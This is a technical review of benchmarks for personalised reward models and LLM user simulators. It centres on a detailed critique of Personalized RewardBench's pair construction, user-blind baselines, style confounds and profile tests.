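
The total error is at most the error the model would make if given the correct context, plus the change in its estimate caused by inferring the wrong context. Suppose the home-care response has a true lead of 2 for a user who feels a duty to their father. Given this context, the model would estimate a lead of 1.5, but it instead infers that the user mainly wants rest and estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from applying the preference and 2.5 from inferring it incorrectly.

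To measure the first part, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, along with two contexts for each pair that reverse which response is better. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if it is the economics of the food industry. A second version replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class, and the model being tested has to infer what that student would want. People checked 100 samples from each version and agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

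Without a context, all the models scored between 49% and 52%, as expected. Models that had not trained on this data scored between 68% and 93% with a written criterion and between 63% and 81% with a scenario. A 7B reward model that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned on similar examples reached 98.5% with a criterion and 96.2% with a scenario. The test is easy by design, since they generated the data so that people would agree on the answers. The results show that fine-tuning can teach a small reward model to apply a stated preference.

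Other reward models may ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to favour bad responses. The preferences of UltraRM, a 13B reward model, still matched those of the Arena users 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's matched 39% of the time, but a model that fully followed the instruction would have scored much lower. The personas of Zollo and colleagues may also have agreed so much because the single reward model that scored responses for all of them largely ignored their descriptions.

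Pitis and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a user's profile could be inferred from their choices. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would. GPT-4 then guessed the profile from some of those labels, and the fine-tuned reward model used the guess to predict the remaining choices. Average accuracy was 53% with no profile and 80% with the true profile. With a guessed profile, it was 64% from 2 choices, 70% from 8, and 76% from 32, so guessing from 32 choices gave 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave.

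Accuracy varied widely between users. One user's choices could be predicted with 78% accuracy without a profile, because that user liked the kind of responses that the reward model scores higher by default. For another, accuracy was only 31% without a profile and 76% with one guessed from 32 choices. For a third, a profile guessed from 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%. The result may not carry over to people, because the same family of models wrote the profiles, made the choices and guessed the profiles from them. Even so, a simulated user of this kind can be inconsistent too. When GPT-4 Turbo received a true profile and scored the responses one at a time, it matched its own earlier labels only 74% of the time.

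### Preferences assigned by psychological theory

Unlike all these tests, *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence about a user that is not closely related to the preference. It tests language models that write personalised answers, not reward models, but both need to infer what a user wants. Each of its 3,504 invented personas has two to four past chats about work and hobbies. The chats give signs of the persona's personality but never mention how they like to cope with distress. The model then has to comfort the persona after an upsetting event, using the coping strategy that suits them. Research on which strategies go with which personality traits determines the right answer.

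Six language models used the right strategy 21.5% of the time on average when given no chats, 24.2% when given a summary of the chats, and 18.4% when given the full chats. Models fine-tuned on thousands of other personas scored 18.0%. The test used only 128 personas, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. When Jiang and colleagues inserted a plain statement of the preferred strategy, two fine-tuned models scored 100%.

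The chats did contain the clues, since models trained to name the persona's main trait from them were right more than 96% of the time. The hard step was linking the trait to the strategy. When Jiang and colleagues tested this step alone, the two fine-tuned models scored 57% and 68%.

It isn't clear that a model should pass this test. The links between traits and strategies are tendencies in a population, and two people with the same trait may want different kinds of comfort. Jiang and colleagues regard the links as weak starting assumptions for users about whom little else is known, and warn that applying them too confidently leads to stereotyping. A model with a perfect score would be treating a personality trait as if it determined how someone wants to be comforted. The benchmark's builders decided which answers are right, and no person with the trait in question has confirmed them.

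In the benchmark's second task, models judge whether a persona's job fits their leisure interests, according to a theory of vocational choice. Fine-tuned models did much better on this task, with 84% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. But the task requires applying a classification, and neither answer represents a user's preference.

### How well language models imitate real users

Researchers often have a language model play the user and take its choices as labels, as Pitis and colleagues did. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the labels will be used, because a simulator can reproduce a population's overall preferences without reliably predicting each person's. For example, if 60% of people prefer response A, a simulator that picks A for each person with a probability of 60% reproduces the overall result but agrees with individuals only 52% of the time.

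In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, an early test on individuals, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, 63.5% on OpinionQA and 59.1% on a set of people's reactions to upsetting news articles.

The description contributed almost nothing to the respectable PRISM result. When GPT-4 also rated its own certainty, it was right 72.7% of the time whether it had the full description or only the least important item from it. It was probably picking the response that most people would like. The description did help a little on OpinionQA, where neither answer is better. Cutting it down in the same way lowered accuracy there from 63.4% to 58.8%.

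People do little better with such descriptions. On 300 OpinionQA questions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers who read the description was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. The main limit was therefore the information in the description, not the model's ability. Dong and colleagues recommend keeping only the cases in which the model's stated certainty is high. GPT-4 was right in 91% of these cases on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA, but they made up only 12% and 16% of all cases. A test restricted to them would leave out most of the hard-to-predict choices, which may be the most personal.

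*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of simulated and real users. It brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original study. Each person talked with four language models without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. GPT-4o went through the same experiment, simulating each participant from their PRISM profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real users did. But in individual judgements, they agreed with their real counterparts far less than people agreed with themselves when they repeated a judgement. The simulated users also chose different and less varied topics, and a model's position on the screen influenced them more.

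The comparison with people's own consistency rules out the explanation that human choices are too random to predict. However, the result applies to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that reported fidelity has improved as models reason better and take in longer contexts. Newer models may well be better at simulating individuals, but confirming this would require repeating the comparison.

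Longer descriptions do not reliably solve the problem. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which studied people's preferences between designs, reports that simulations with detailed personas, including demographics and personality, gave much the same preferences as simulations with no personal details. Past choices seem more promising, since they helped judges more than demographics did on PRISM. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method that shows the model a person's earlier judgements, their later explanations, and data on how they used the interface. The method first predicts whether the person has any preference between two responses, then which one they prefer. Dong and colleagues found that models seldom declared a tie even when they could, and the first step addresses this weakness.

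Some researchers instead measure how closely a simulated user's conversation resembles the original. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini both to play the users and to judge the resemblance. When the judge's scores for two simulations were one point apart, its preference agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time. When they were at least three points apart, it agreed 97.4% of the time. This supports using the judge to compare conversational behaviour. But a simulated user could write just like the original person and still choose a different response, which can only be detected by comparing its choices with that person's.

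## Pairs built to differ only in personal fit

In Personalized RewardBench (April 2026), Ma and colleagues try to combine the real preferences from recorded choices with the more closely matched responses that simulation allows. They start with questions real people asked and what those people wrote about the answers they wanted. For each question, a language model then writes two answers, one that addresses the person's wishes and one that avoids them. These people never saw either answer, so the benchmark relies on an inference about which one they would have chosen.

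### Where the questions and criteria come from

Ma and colleagues took their questions from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a benchmark for personalised question answering. Salemi and Zamani decided against asking people to choose between answers, because people can choose only among the answers they see, which may not include one they would really like, and because a single annotation session can't produce the long history that personalisation needs.

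Salemi and Zamani used Stack Exchange posts from *SE-PQA* (2023), an older collection that records what each asker had written before posting the question. Each post has a title, phrased as a question, and a longer description of what the asker needs to know. They give the answering model only the title and withhold the description to judge the answer against. The asker's earlier posts serve as the user profile.

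A language model first removed posts whose questions have the same answer for everybody. It then removed posts whose description did not make clear what a good answer should address. For each remaining post, it listed the points a good answer should address as the asker's rubric aspects. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this for the test questions.

To validate the aspects, Salemi and Zamani had two annotators rate them for 100 questions. The average rating was 4.9 out of 5, and the annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A rating of 5 meant that the aspects contained every important need mentioned in the description, so the high average shows that Gemini left little out. A trivial or invented aspect would not have lowered the rating, and the annotators had not asked the questions themselves.

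The list of aspects also seems to depend on which model extracts it. Gemini extracted 4.6 to 5.1 aspects per test question, depending on the subject area. For the training questions, Salemi and Zamani used the cheaper Gemma 2, which extracted only 2.7 to 3.1. The training descriptions are somewhat shorter, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

It is debatable how far these aspects are preferences. For example, a post titled "Should my father move into a care home?" might have a description saying that the asker's sister lives nearby and that the family's savings will last two years. The aspects might then be "sharing care with a sibling" and "costs over two years". They are personal, because someone else with the same question would need different information. But they reflect the asker's situation more than their taste, and a chatbot user would probably have included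 those details in the prompt. A model may therefore fail to address them only because the benchmark withholds that context. The aspects also concern what an answer should cover, so they leave out most preferences about tone, length and formatting.

### How much a user's history reveals

To score an answer, Salemi and Zamani have an LLM judge rate how well it covers each aspect, from 0 to 2. If $s_i(y)$ is the rating of answer $y$ on aspect $i$ and there are $n$ aspects, the score is

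$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i(y)}{2}$$

Ratings of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 therefore give a score of 0.5. On 100 pairs of answers, this method picked the same answer as human annotators 73% of the time, compared with 58% when the judge gave each answer a single overall rating.

Salemi and Zamani used this score to test whether a user's history helps a model answer. They gave three models no history, ten posts from a random user's history, or ten posts from the asker's own history. In a fourth version, a second model, called a planner, used the asker's posts to predict the aspects before the first model wrote its answer.

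| Answering model | No history | Random user's | Asker's own | Asker's own, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The asker's own posts were much more useful than a stranger's, mainly because a stranger's posts made the answers worse. Compared with no history, the asker's own posts helped Gemma a good deal but the other two models hardly at all. The planner helped all three. But it was trained on other users' aspects, so some of its benefit may come from having learned what people on these forums usually want. Its results improved as it received more of the asker's posts, which suggests that the history also helps.

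Past questions are therefore a weak guide to what the user wants this time, and that alone may make a personal reward model that relies on them perform poorly.

### From criteria to pairs

Personalized RewardBench uses all 2,830 LaMP-QA test questions, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. Askers have an average of 112 to 159 earlier posts, depending on the area. For each question, Ma and colleagues use the retrieval model Contriever to find the asker's ten most relevant earlier posts. These posts, including their descriptions, become the user profile.

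Gemini-3-Flash then writes both responses. (An appendix instead names Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the model used for "benchmark generation".) The two prompts are almost identical. Each contains the question, the profile and the list of aspects, and each tells the model to match the user's style and to answer within 100 words. The only important difference is that one prompt presents the aspects as things the user expects to see, and the other presents the same aspects as things to avoid. If $q$ is the question, $u$ the profile and $R_u$ the user's aspects, Ma and colleagues write this as

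$$y_{\text{chosen}} = \mathrm{LLM}(q, u, R_u), \qquad y_{\text{rejected}} = \mathrm{LLM}(q, u, \neg R_u)$$

The shared instructions rule out some easy ways to tell the responses apart. Both are short and come from the same capable model. Both also draw on the user's history, so a reward model can't do well just by favouring the response that mentions it.

A model that is given the aspects may still not cover them in its answer. In *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a model that can see the aspects to train one that can't. They discard every LaMP-QA question on which the first model's answer doesn't fully cover every aspect. The chosen responses in Personalized RewardBench are limited to 100 words, which leaves roughly 20 words for each of about five aspects. Ma and colleagues therefore had annotators review every response,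 and regenerated the unsatisfactory ones.

An assistant that knew nothing about the aspects would still cover some of them by chance, but Gemini had instructions to avoid them all in the rejected response, so the two responses probably differ more in personal fit than two ordinary drafts would. Gemini also did not write the rejected response to meet a second user's aspects. The benchmark therefore contains no preference reversals, and a user-blind reward model will not necessarily score 50%.

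### One pair in detail

Ma and colleagues chose their printed example because it is the first item in the society and culture set, not because it was favourable. The question is "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" In earlier posts, the same user had asked about communicating with a supervisor, losing interest in research and bringing computing into their work.

The advice in the chosen response is to have an open conversation with the supervisor and to propose a move towards "Discipline C", a newer field that interests the user more than the two they have been working in. In the rejected response, the advice is to make the same move, or one towards computing, because the current work has gone stale and the final examination will be hard for someone who doubts the project's importance. The responses compare as follows on the five aspects:

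| Aspect | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the supervisor's guidance on motivation | A link between her feedback on the older fields and the user's boredom | Nothing |
| Comparison of the proposed methodologies | A preference for Discipline C, with little comparison | A preference for Discipline C or computing, with little comparison |
| Communication with the supervisor | An open conversation with a concrete proposal | Nothing |
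| Middle ground or alternative approach | A change of direction | Much the same change of direction |
| Effect on productivity and data collection | A likely gain in productivity, nothing on data | Nothing |

The chosen response is better on three aspects and about equal on the other two. The biggest difference is that the rejected response never mentions the supervisor, although the user asked whether to tell the supervisor. Almost anyone who asked this would want an answer, so a reward model could pick the chosen response for its relevance without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this aspect overlaps with ordinary professional etiquette, and they regard some overlap between personal and general criteria as unavoidable.

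### How reward models are scored

Scalar reward models score each response separately and get a pair right only if the chosen response scores higher, so a tie counts as an error. Generative reward models are LLM judges that receive both responses together, in shuffled order.

Shuffling stops a judge from benefiting from a preference for one position, but it doesn't make the judge's choices more reliable. When Salemi and Zamani reversed the order of two answers, Qwen 2.5 32B changed its choice in 78% of cases. With a random order, a judge like that would get half of those cases right by luck, so its accuracy could not exceed 61% even if it were right in all the others. That test used different pairs and an older model, but position may also cause some of the errors that generative models make on Personalized RewardBench. Testing every pair in both orders would show how many.

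For the main results, Ma and colleagues left the user profile out of the general reward models' input because these models were trained only on prompts and responses, and adding raw profiles lowered their accuracy. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, with one figure per model size where there are several sizes.

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
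|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalar* | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1B / 3B / 8B) | 62.1 / 60.9 / 66.6 | 70.8 / 70.4 / 67.0 | 67.9 / 69.2 / 71.9 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B / 7B / 20B) | 48.5 / 66.0 / 63.2 | 59.0 / 71.7 / 67.3 | 55.8 / 75.0 / 67.1 |
| *Generative* | | | |
| RM-R1 (7B / 14B) | 65.1 / 64.8 | 69.4 / 69.0 | 67.7 / 69.7 |
| R3 (4B / 8B / 14B) | 62.7 / 67.8 / 66.9 | 66.9 / 67.5 / 70.1 | 68.2 / 68.9 / 71.9 |
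| mR3 (4B / 8B / 14B) | 61.5 / 64.3 / 60.2 | 67.1 / 67.5 / 67.1 | 68.5 / 66.3 / 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| *Fine-tuned on Llama 3.1 8B* | | | |
| Bradley-Terry | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| GPO | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

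### What the general models' scores mean

Gemini-3-Flash reached the highest score in the table, 75.94%, on lifestyle questions. The scores are user-blind, so they measure only how often a model can use the question and the two responses to guess what the asker wanted. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the top score that the best reward models struggle with personalisation. Gemini's average over the three areas was 74.6%, which a model would get if it knew the answer to about half of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

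Gemini-3-Flash may also have an advantage here because it wrote both responses in each pair. The one it wrote under normal instructions may be closer to how it would usually answer the question than the one in which it had to avoid certain topics. A general bias toward its own text wouldn't help, since it would apply to both responses. Nobody has tested whether this advantage exists. A different model could write a second set of pairs to see whether Gemini keeps its lead of almost four points over the next best model.

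All the scalar models except the smallest InternLM2 model score between 60% and 75%. Larger models are not reliably better. The 20B InternLM2 model scores about five points lower on average than the 7B version, which is too large a drop to be chance. Most of the other differences between sizes are small, and each scalar model's figure has a margin of error of about ±3 points. The 7B InternLM2 model averages 70.9%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about three points above GPT-5.1.

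Arts questions are the hardest for 16 of the 17 general models. The same pattern appears in LaMP-QA, where answers written without a user's history covered the fewest aspects on arts questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.37 on arts, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 in the other two areas. Apparently, it is harder to guess from a question's title what the asker wants to know about films or books, which makes the arts pairs the best of the three sets for testing personal preference.

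These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the newest in the table, came out in February, so the scores are a lower limit on what a user-blind model can now do. Later work still uses LaMP-QA's questions, but to evaluate written answers. For example, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested how well the 8B Skywork and 7B InternLM2 models choose among a policy's drafts on LaMP-QA and other datasets, and found that both captured little of the possible improvement.

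### Why the personal reward models had to change

The fine-tuned personal reward models do no better than the general ones, and PAL performs close to chance. These results are weak evidence about the methods, because Ma and colleagues could not run them as designed. GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe all need a user's past choices or ratings, but each user here has only one question.

Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the choices with text. They changed PAL so that a small network predicts the user's weights from their five most recent posts, and they gave VPL the user's profile as part of the prompt. They removed GPO's scored examples. They also removed SynthesizeMe's demonstrations, leaving at most a numerical summary of a persona. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, those demonstrations had helped the largest LLM judge more than the persona did.

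The training data may matter just as much. All five fine-tuned models learned from the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench, which has only 1,338 pairs. InternLM2 7B learned from 2.4 million preference judgements, according to Ma, Zhang and Zhao. The base model also had a large effect. When Ma and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry model on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, without persona summaries, it scored between 69% and 71% in all three areas, 10 to 14 points higher than the 8B version. A gap that large suggests a problem with how the 8B models trained.

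It is also unclear how much information about the user the fine-tuned models received. Ma and colleagues label these scores "without profile", but in their appendix they describe the Bradley-Terry model in that condition as still receiving some profile text. The scores are therefore not a clean user-blind baseline for the personalized methods.

LaMP-QA has the data for a fairer test. A user's earlier posts also have descriptions, so researchers could use the same procedure to extract aspects from them and produce a pair of responses for each post. Ten earlier posts would give ten labelled pairs per user, enough for VPL to compute its vector or for PAL and LoRe to fit their weights. The methods could then run much as their designers intended, though the labels would be inferred from what people wrote, as they are in the benchmark.

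## Whether personal preference is the only difference

Ma and colleagues make a weaker and a stronger claim about the pairs in Personalized RewardBench, and their data support only the weaker one. In their abstract, they call personal preference the "primary" difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In their conclusion, they write that the two are equivalent in general quality and differ "exclusively" in how well they meet the user's needs. If the stronger claim were true, a reward model with no information about the user would score about 50%, and any score above that would measure personalisation.

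### The human ratings

Annotators rated both responses in all 2,830 pairs on a five-point scale for how well each covers the user's rubric aspects. The final chosen responses average about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Annotators rated the chosen response higher in 2,827 pairs and gave equal ratings in the other three. The ratings are so consistent partly because Ma and colleagues replaced unsatisfactory responses with regenerated ones, in two rounds. The annotators hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they could confirm that a response covered the listed aspects but not that the asker would have preferred it.

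The chosen responses also rated 0.27 to 0.67 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Ma and colleagues emphasise that both responses are good by these standards, and the gaps are small compared with the 3.4 points for personal fit. But a user-blind model doesn't know the user's aspects, and even a small lead in general quality can help it pick the chosen response in many pairs. Suppose the lead in one of these qualities is normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of one point. A model that always picked the better response on that quality would be right 61% of the time if the average lead were 0.27 points, and 75% if it were 0.67. Nearly all the user-blind scores on the benchmark fall roughly in that range. The standard deviation is an assumption, but the example shows that gaps of this size could explain the scores.

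Some of the gap may itself reflect personal fit, because an annotator who knows what the asker wanted will find a response that omits it less helpful. This explanation works less well for factuality, where the chosen responses also lead by at least 0.27 points.

An LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, rated the chosen and rejected responses closer together in personal fit than the annotators did. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the chosen responses 0.86 and the rejected ones 0.39 for covering the aspects, while the annotators' ratings convert to 0.97 and 0.12. The judge still scored the chosen response higher in 97.5% of pairs. The rejected responses may therefore cover more of what the user wanted than the annotators' ratings indicate. In the PhD example, for example, both responses recommend much the same change of direction.

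### Reading a score without the profile

Ma and colleagues address the objection that reward models score 60% to 76% without seeing the user's profile. They attribute these scores to overlap between personal criteria and common standards such as clear structure and practical advice, as in the PhD example. They argue that the overlap is limited because a model given the true rubric aspects scores over 97%. They think the remaining gap of more than 20 points comes from personal preferences that a model can't infer from surface cues.

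The first part of this reply is convincing. It means that a higher score without the profile shows only that a model better predicts what people who ask such questions usually want.

The second part assumes that the best user-blind models have already found everything that doesn't depend on the user. Gemini-3-Flash averages 74.6% over the three subject areas, 24 points below the model given the aspects. If Ma and colleagues had not tested Gemini, the best average would have been InternLM2 7B's 70.9%, and by the same reasoning personal preference would have accounted for 28 points. But testing a better model doesn't change how personal users' preferences are. The gap is only an upper limit on how much knowing the user could add to the best blind score.

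The true figure could be much lower because of how Ma and colleagues built the pairs. They instructed the model that wrote the rejected response to avoid certain topics, including some that any good answer would cover. A reward model could learn to spot a response that avoids the obvious point without knowing anything about the user.

One could measure this by building more pairs from LaMP-QA's 24,333 training questions with the same procedure, training a reward model on them without any information about the user, and testing it on the benchmark. If it scored 90%, personal information could improve accuracy by at most 10 points.

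### Style and wording

Ma and colleagues ran a restricted version of this test, using only style. They trained two simple classifiers on 80% of the users to tell chosen from rejected responses, and tested them on the other 20%. One classifier received only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", which carry almost no information about the topic. The other received five measurements: length, average sentence length, number of sentences, punctuation and variety of vocabulary.

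| Accuracy (%) | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Five style measurements | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

Neither classifier exceeds 65%, and Ma and colleagues conclude from this that style can't reliably separate the responses. But 65% is a high score on this benchmark. On arts questions, the function-word classifier scores higher than nine of the 17 general models, though the comparison is rough because the classifier's arts test covers only about 150 users.

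The classifiers' accuracy may also understate how much style reveals. If they judged one response at a time, their task was harder than a reward model's, which only has to rank two responses. Under standard assumptions (bell-shaped scores with equal spread), a classifier that is right about 65% of single responses would rank about 71% of pairs correctly.

These results show that style contains a clue, but they don't show that reward models use it, because the classifiers were trained on pairs from the benchmark and the general reward models were not. To test whether the reward models depend on wording, Ma and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 32B paraphrase every response and then retested six scalar models. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, which is good evidence that the scores don't depend much on exact phrasing.

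The unparaphrased scores in this check don't match the benchmark's main results, however:

| Model | Average in main results (%) | Before paraphrasing (%) | After paraphrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.5 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
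| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

The first two columns should be nearly identical, but they differ by up to 6.5 points, about three times the largest effect of paraphrasing. Ma and colleagues may have used a subset or an earlier version of the pairs. Until they explain the discrepancy, the result of the check applies only to the pairs they used, which may not be the published ones.

Ma and colleagues' third check measures word overlap with ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The two responses in a pair score about 0.4 against each other. Chosen responses score 0.30 to 0.34 against the user's aspects, and rejected ones score 0.18 to 0.21. Ma and colleagues infer that the responses are similar in style and differ in whether they address the aspects. The inference about aspects is sound, but the one about style is weaker, because two responses can share many words and still differ consistently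 in sentence length or punctuation, as the classifier results showed.

Paraphrasing lowered the overlap within pairs from 0.40 to 0.34, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that it erased any template. But a clue that separates chosen from rejected responses is a difference between them, and lower overlap doesn't show that paraphrasing removed that difference. Retraining the style classifiers on the paraphrased responses would test whether it did.

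### What the oracle proves

Ma and colleagues give Gemini-3-Flash the true rubric aspects and call it an oracle. It scores 97.8% on arts, 99.1% on lifestyle and 98.6% on society. From this, they argue that other models score low because they fail to infer and apply the user's criteria, not because the labels are noisy.

The oracle does show that the labels are consistent with the aspects. This was to be expected, since the aspects determined what went into each response. There is a reason to be suspicious of the result, because Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the responses and has the highest user-blind score, so it might be recognising its own habits. The scores from Qwen 2.5 32B largely remove this worry for the oracle. Qwen also had the aspects, and it favoured the chosen response almost as often. (The appendix that names Qwen as the generator doesn't change this, because then Gemini would be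 the independent check.)

A model would not necessarily reach 98% by reading the user's profile. The aspects come from the description attached to the current question, as Qiu and colleagues note, and that question may involve needs that the user's past questions never mentioned. For example, if someone who has only posted about gardening asks whether their father should move into a care home, the profile won't show that their sister lives nearby.

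The highest score a profile allows is therefore between the user-blind ceiling and the oracle's score. Suppose that general quality settles half of the pairs and a user-blind model guesses on the rest, which gives 75%. If the user's history settles a third of the remaining pairs, a model that used the history perfectly would score 83%. It would still be 15 points below the oracle, and no reward model could gain those points from that history. To estimate the real limit, researchers could ask careful human readers to study a user's past posts and pick the response the user would prefer.

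### Adding the profile

Adding the user's past posts to the prompts of general reward models made the models less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the models' training.

A second reason may be that the rejected responses contain more details from the user's past. Gemini had the profile when it wrote both responses, but it had to avoid the aspects in the rejected one, so it may have filled more of its 100 words with such details. In the PhD example, the rejected response mentions the user's work in ethnomusicology and open-source ethics, and the chosen one doesn't. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses reflecting the user's history could then favor the wrong response. Measuring how much each response overlaps with the profile would test this.

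Ma and colleagues also tried a planner, as Salemi and Zamani had done for written answers. They trained a language model on LaMP-QA's training questions to predict the rubric aspects from the question and the profile, and gave the reward model these predictions instead of the raw posts. Accuracy returned to what it had been without a profile, and often exceeded it. They conclude that the profile is valuable but hard to use.

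Besides the user's profile, however, the planner could see the current question and, like Salemi and Zamani's planner, had learned from other users what people on these forums want. Even a generic list of points that a good answer should cover would favour the chosen response, because the rejected one had to leave out some of those points. The planner was not compared with one that had the same training but saw only the question. If that planner's predictions helped reward models just as much, the profile would have added nothing.

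The fine-tuned models avoid the mismatch because they can train with information about the user. For these models, the "profile" is an extra summary of the user's persona, and some versions labelled "without profile" apparently still received other profile text. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the three areas.

| Method | 8B, without | 8B, with | 3B, without | 3B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
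| Bradley-Terry | 59.2 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| GPO | 64.3 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 66.1 |
| VPL | 64.2 | 66.6 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| PAL | 49.9 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 52.7 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.2 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 67.1 |

The profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and subject area with the larger base model, but in only 5 with the smaller one. Ma and colleagues suggest that a profile helps when the base model leaves room for improvement, and describe the losses on the smaller model as slight. That description fits Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe but not PAL, which lost 5 to 7 points in every area. PAL's losses are also inconsistent with the explanation, since it had plenty of room to improve.

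In all three areas, the most accurate fine-tuned model is the 3B Bradley-Terry model without the persona summary. Many of the changes are small enough to come from chance differences between training runs. These experiments don't show that knowing about the user improves scores on the benchmark, but they don't rule it out either, because the methods had so little suitable training data.

### Another user's profile

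A profile might help a model because it describes the person, or only because it shows what kind of people use the forum. Comparing the model with and without the profile can't separate these explanations. Giving the model someone else's profile can, and several researchers have tried this on other benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues' reward model preferred answers written without the user's profile 54.8% of the time when it was given the profile and 62.5% of the time when it wasn't. Replacing the profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this difference, so the other 43% of the apparent effect of knowing the user didn't depend on having the right user's profile. The share that did depend on it ranged from 66% for users who give a lot of feedback to 34% for those who give none.

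Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that the choice of the other user matters too. They used an older task in which a language model sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user's history. The researchers replaced these six with articles from a random user, from the user whose articles were most similar, or from several users. For the articles from several users, they matched each replacement to the original article's category and picked texts as similar as possible.

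| History supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4 |
| Mixture from several users, matched by category | 78.4 |
| Similar user's | 75.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2 |
| None, for the same model | 74.5 |
| None, for a model trained without histories | 77.1 |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points. Most of that loss came from articles on the wrong topics, which misled the model, so the drop is weaker evidence of personalisation than its size suggests. With the user's own history, the model scored only 2.3 points higher than a model that had learned to work without any. The loss was 3.6 points with a similar user's history and 0.9 points with the matched mixture. For users who weren't in the training data, their own history gave a score 0.65 points higher than a similar user's history did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

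Romanova and colleagues studied classification rather than preferences, so their figures may not carry over to reward models. But the same problem appears in LaMP-QA. GPT-4o-mini wrote worse answers when given a random user's posts than when given none, and the asker's own posts did not improve its answers.

A useful test on Personalized RewardBench would therefore replace the PhD student's posts with another PhD student's rather than a gardener's. It would also include a model trained without profiles. Romanova and colleagues also recommend testing on unseen users. The fine-tuned models in Personalized RewardBench already meet this condition because they were trained on Chatbot Arena.

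*Less Is Personal* (2026) applies the same idea to single records in a user's profile. It replaces one record with similar records from other people and measures how much more the user's own record helps. It counts this difference only if the complete profile also beats an empty one. Otherwise, a harmful profile could look personal merely because the replacements did even more harm. The GPT-4o-mini result shows why this condition is needed, since comparing the asker's history only with random posts would have suggested an improvement that didn't happen.

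### The same pair, judged by a second person

Changing the profile tests the reward model. To test the pairs themselves, researchers would have to change the person who judges them.

The data behind *PERSONAJUDGE* come closest to making personal preference the only difference. Trained annotators compared responses in 700 conversations for helpfulness and 700 for harmlessness, with about three annotators for each conversation. Language models then predicted each annotator's judgements from a few earlier ones, made either by that annotator or by others. The annotator's own judgements led to better predictions for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. If it made no difference whose judgements the model was given, a result of 15 or more out of 21 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

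Topic is less likely to explain the differences between annotators here, because the researchers chose the conversations. The differences may still reflect something narrower than personal preference. The annotators were applying set criteria to conversations other people had written, and some annotators were readier than others to call two responses equal.

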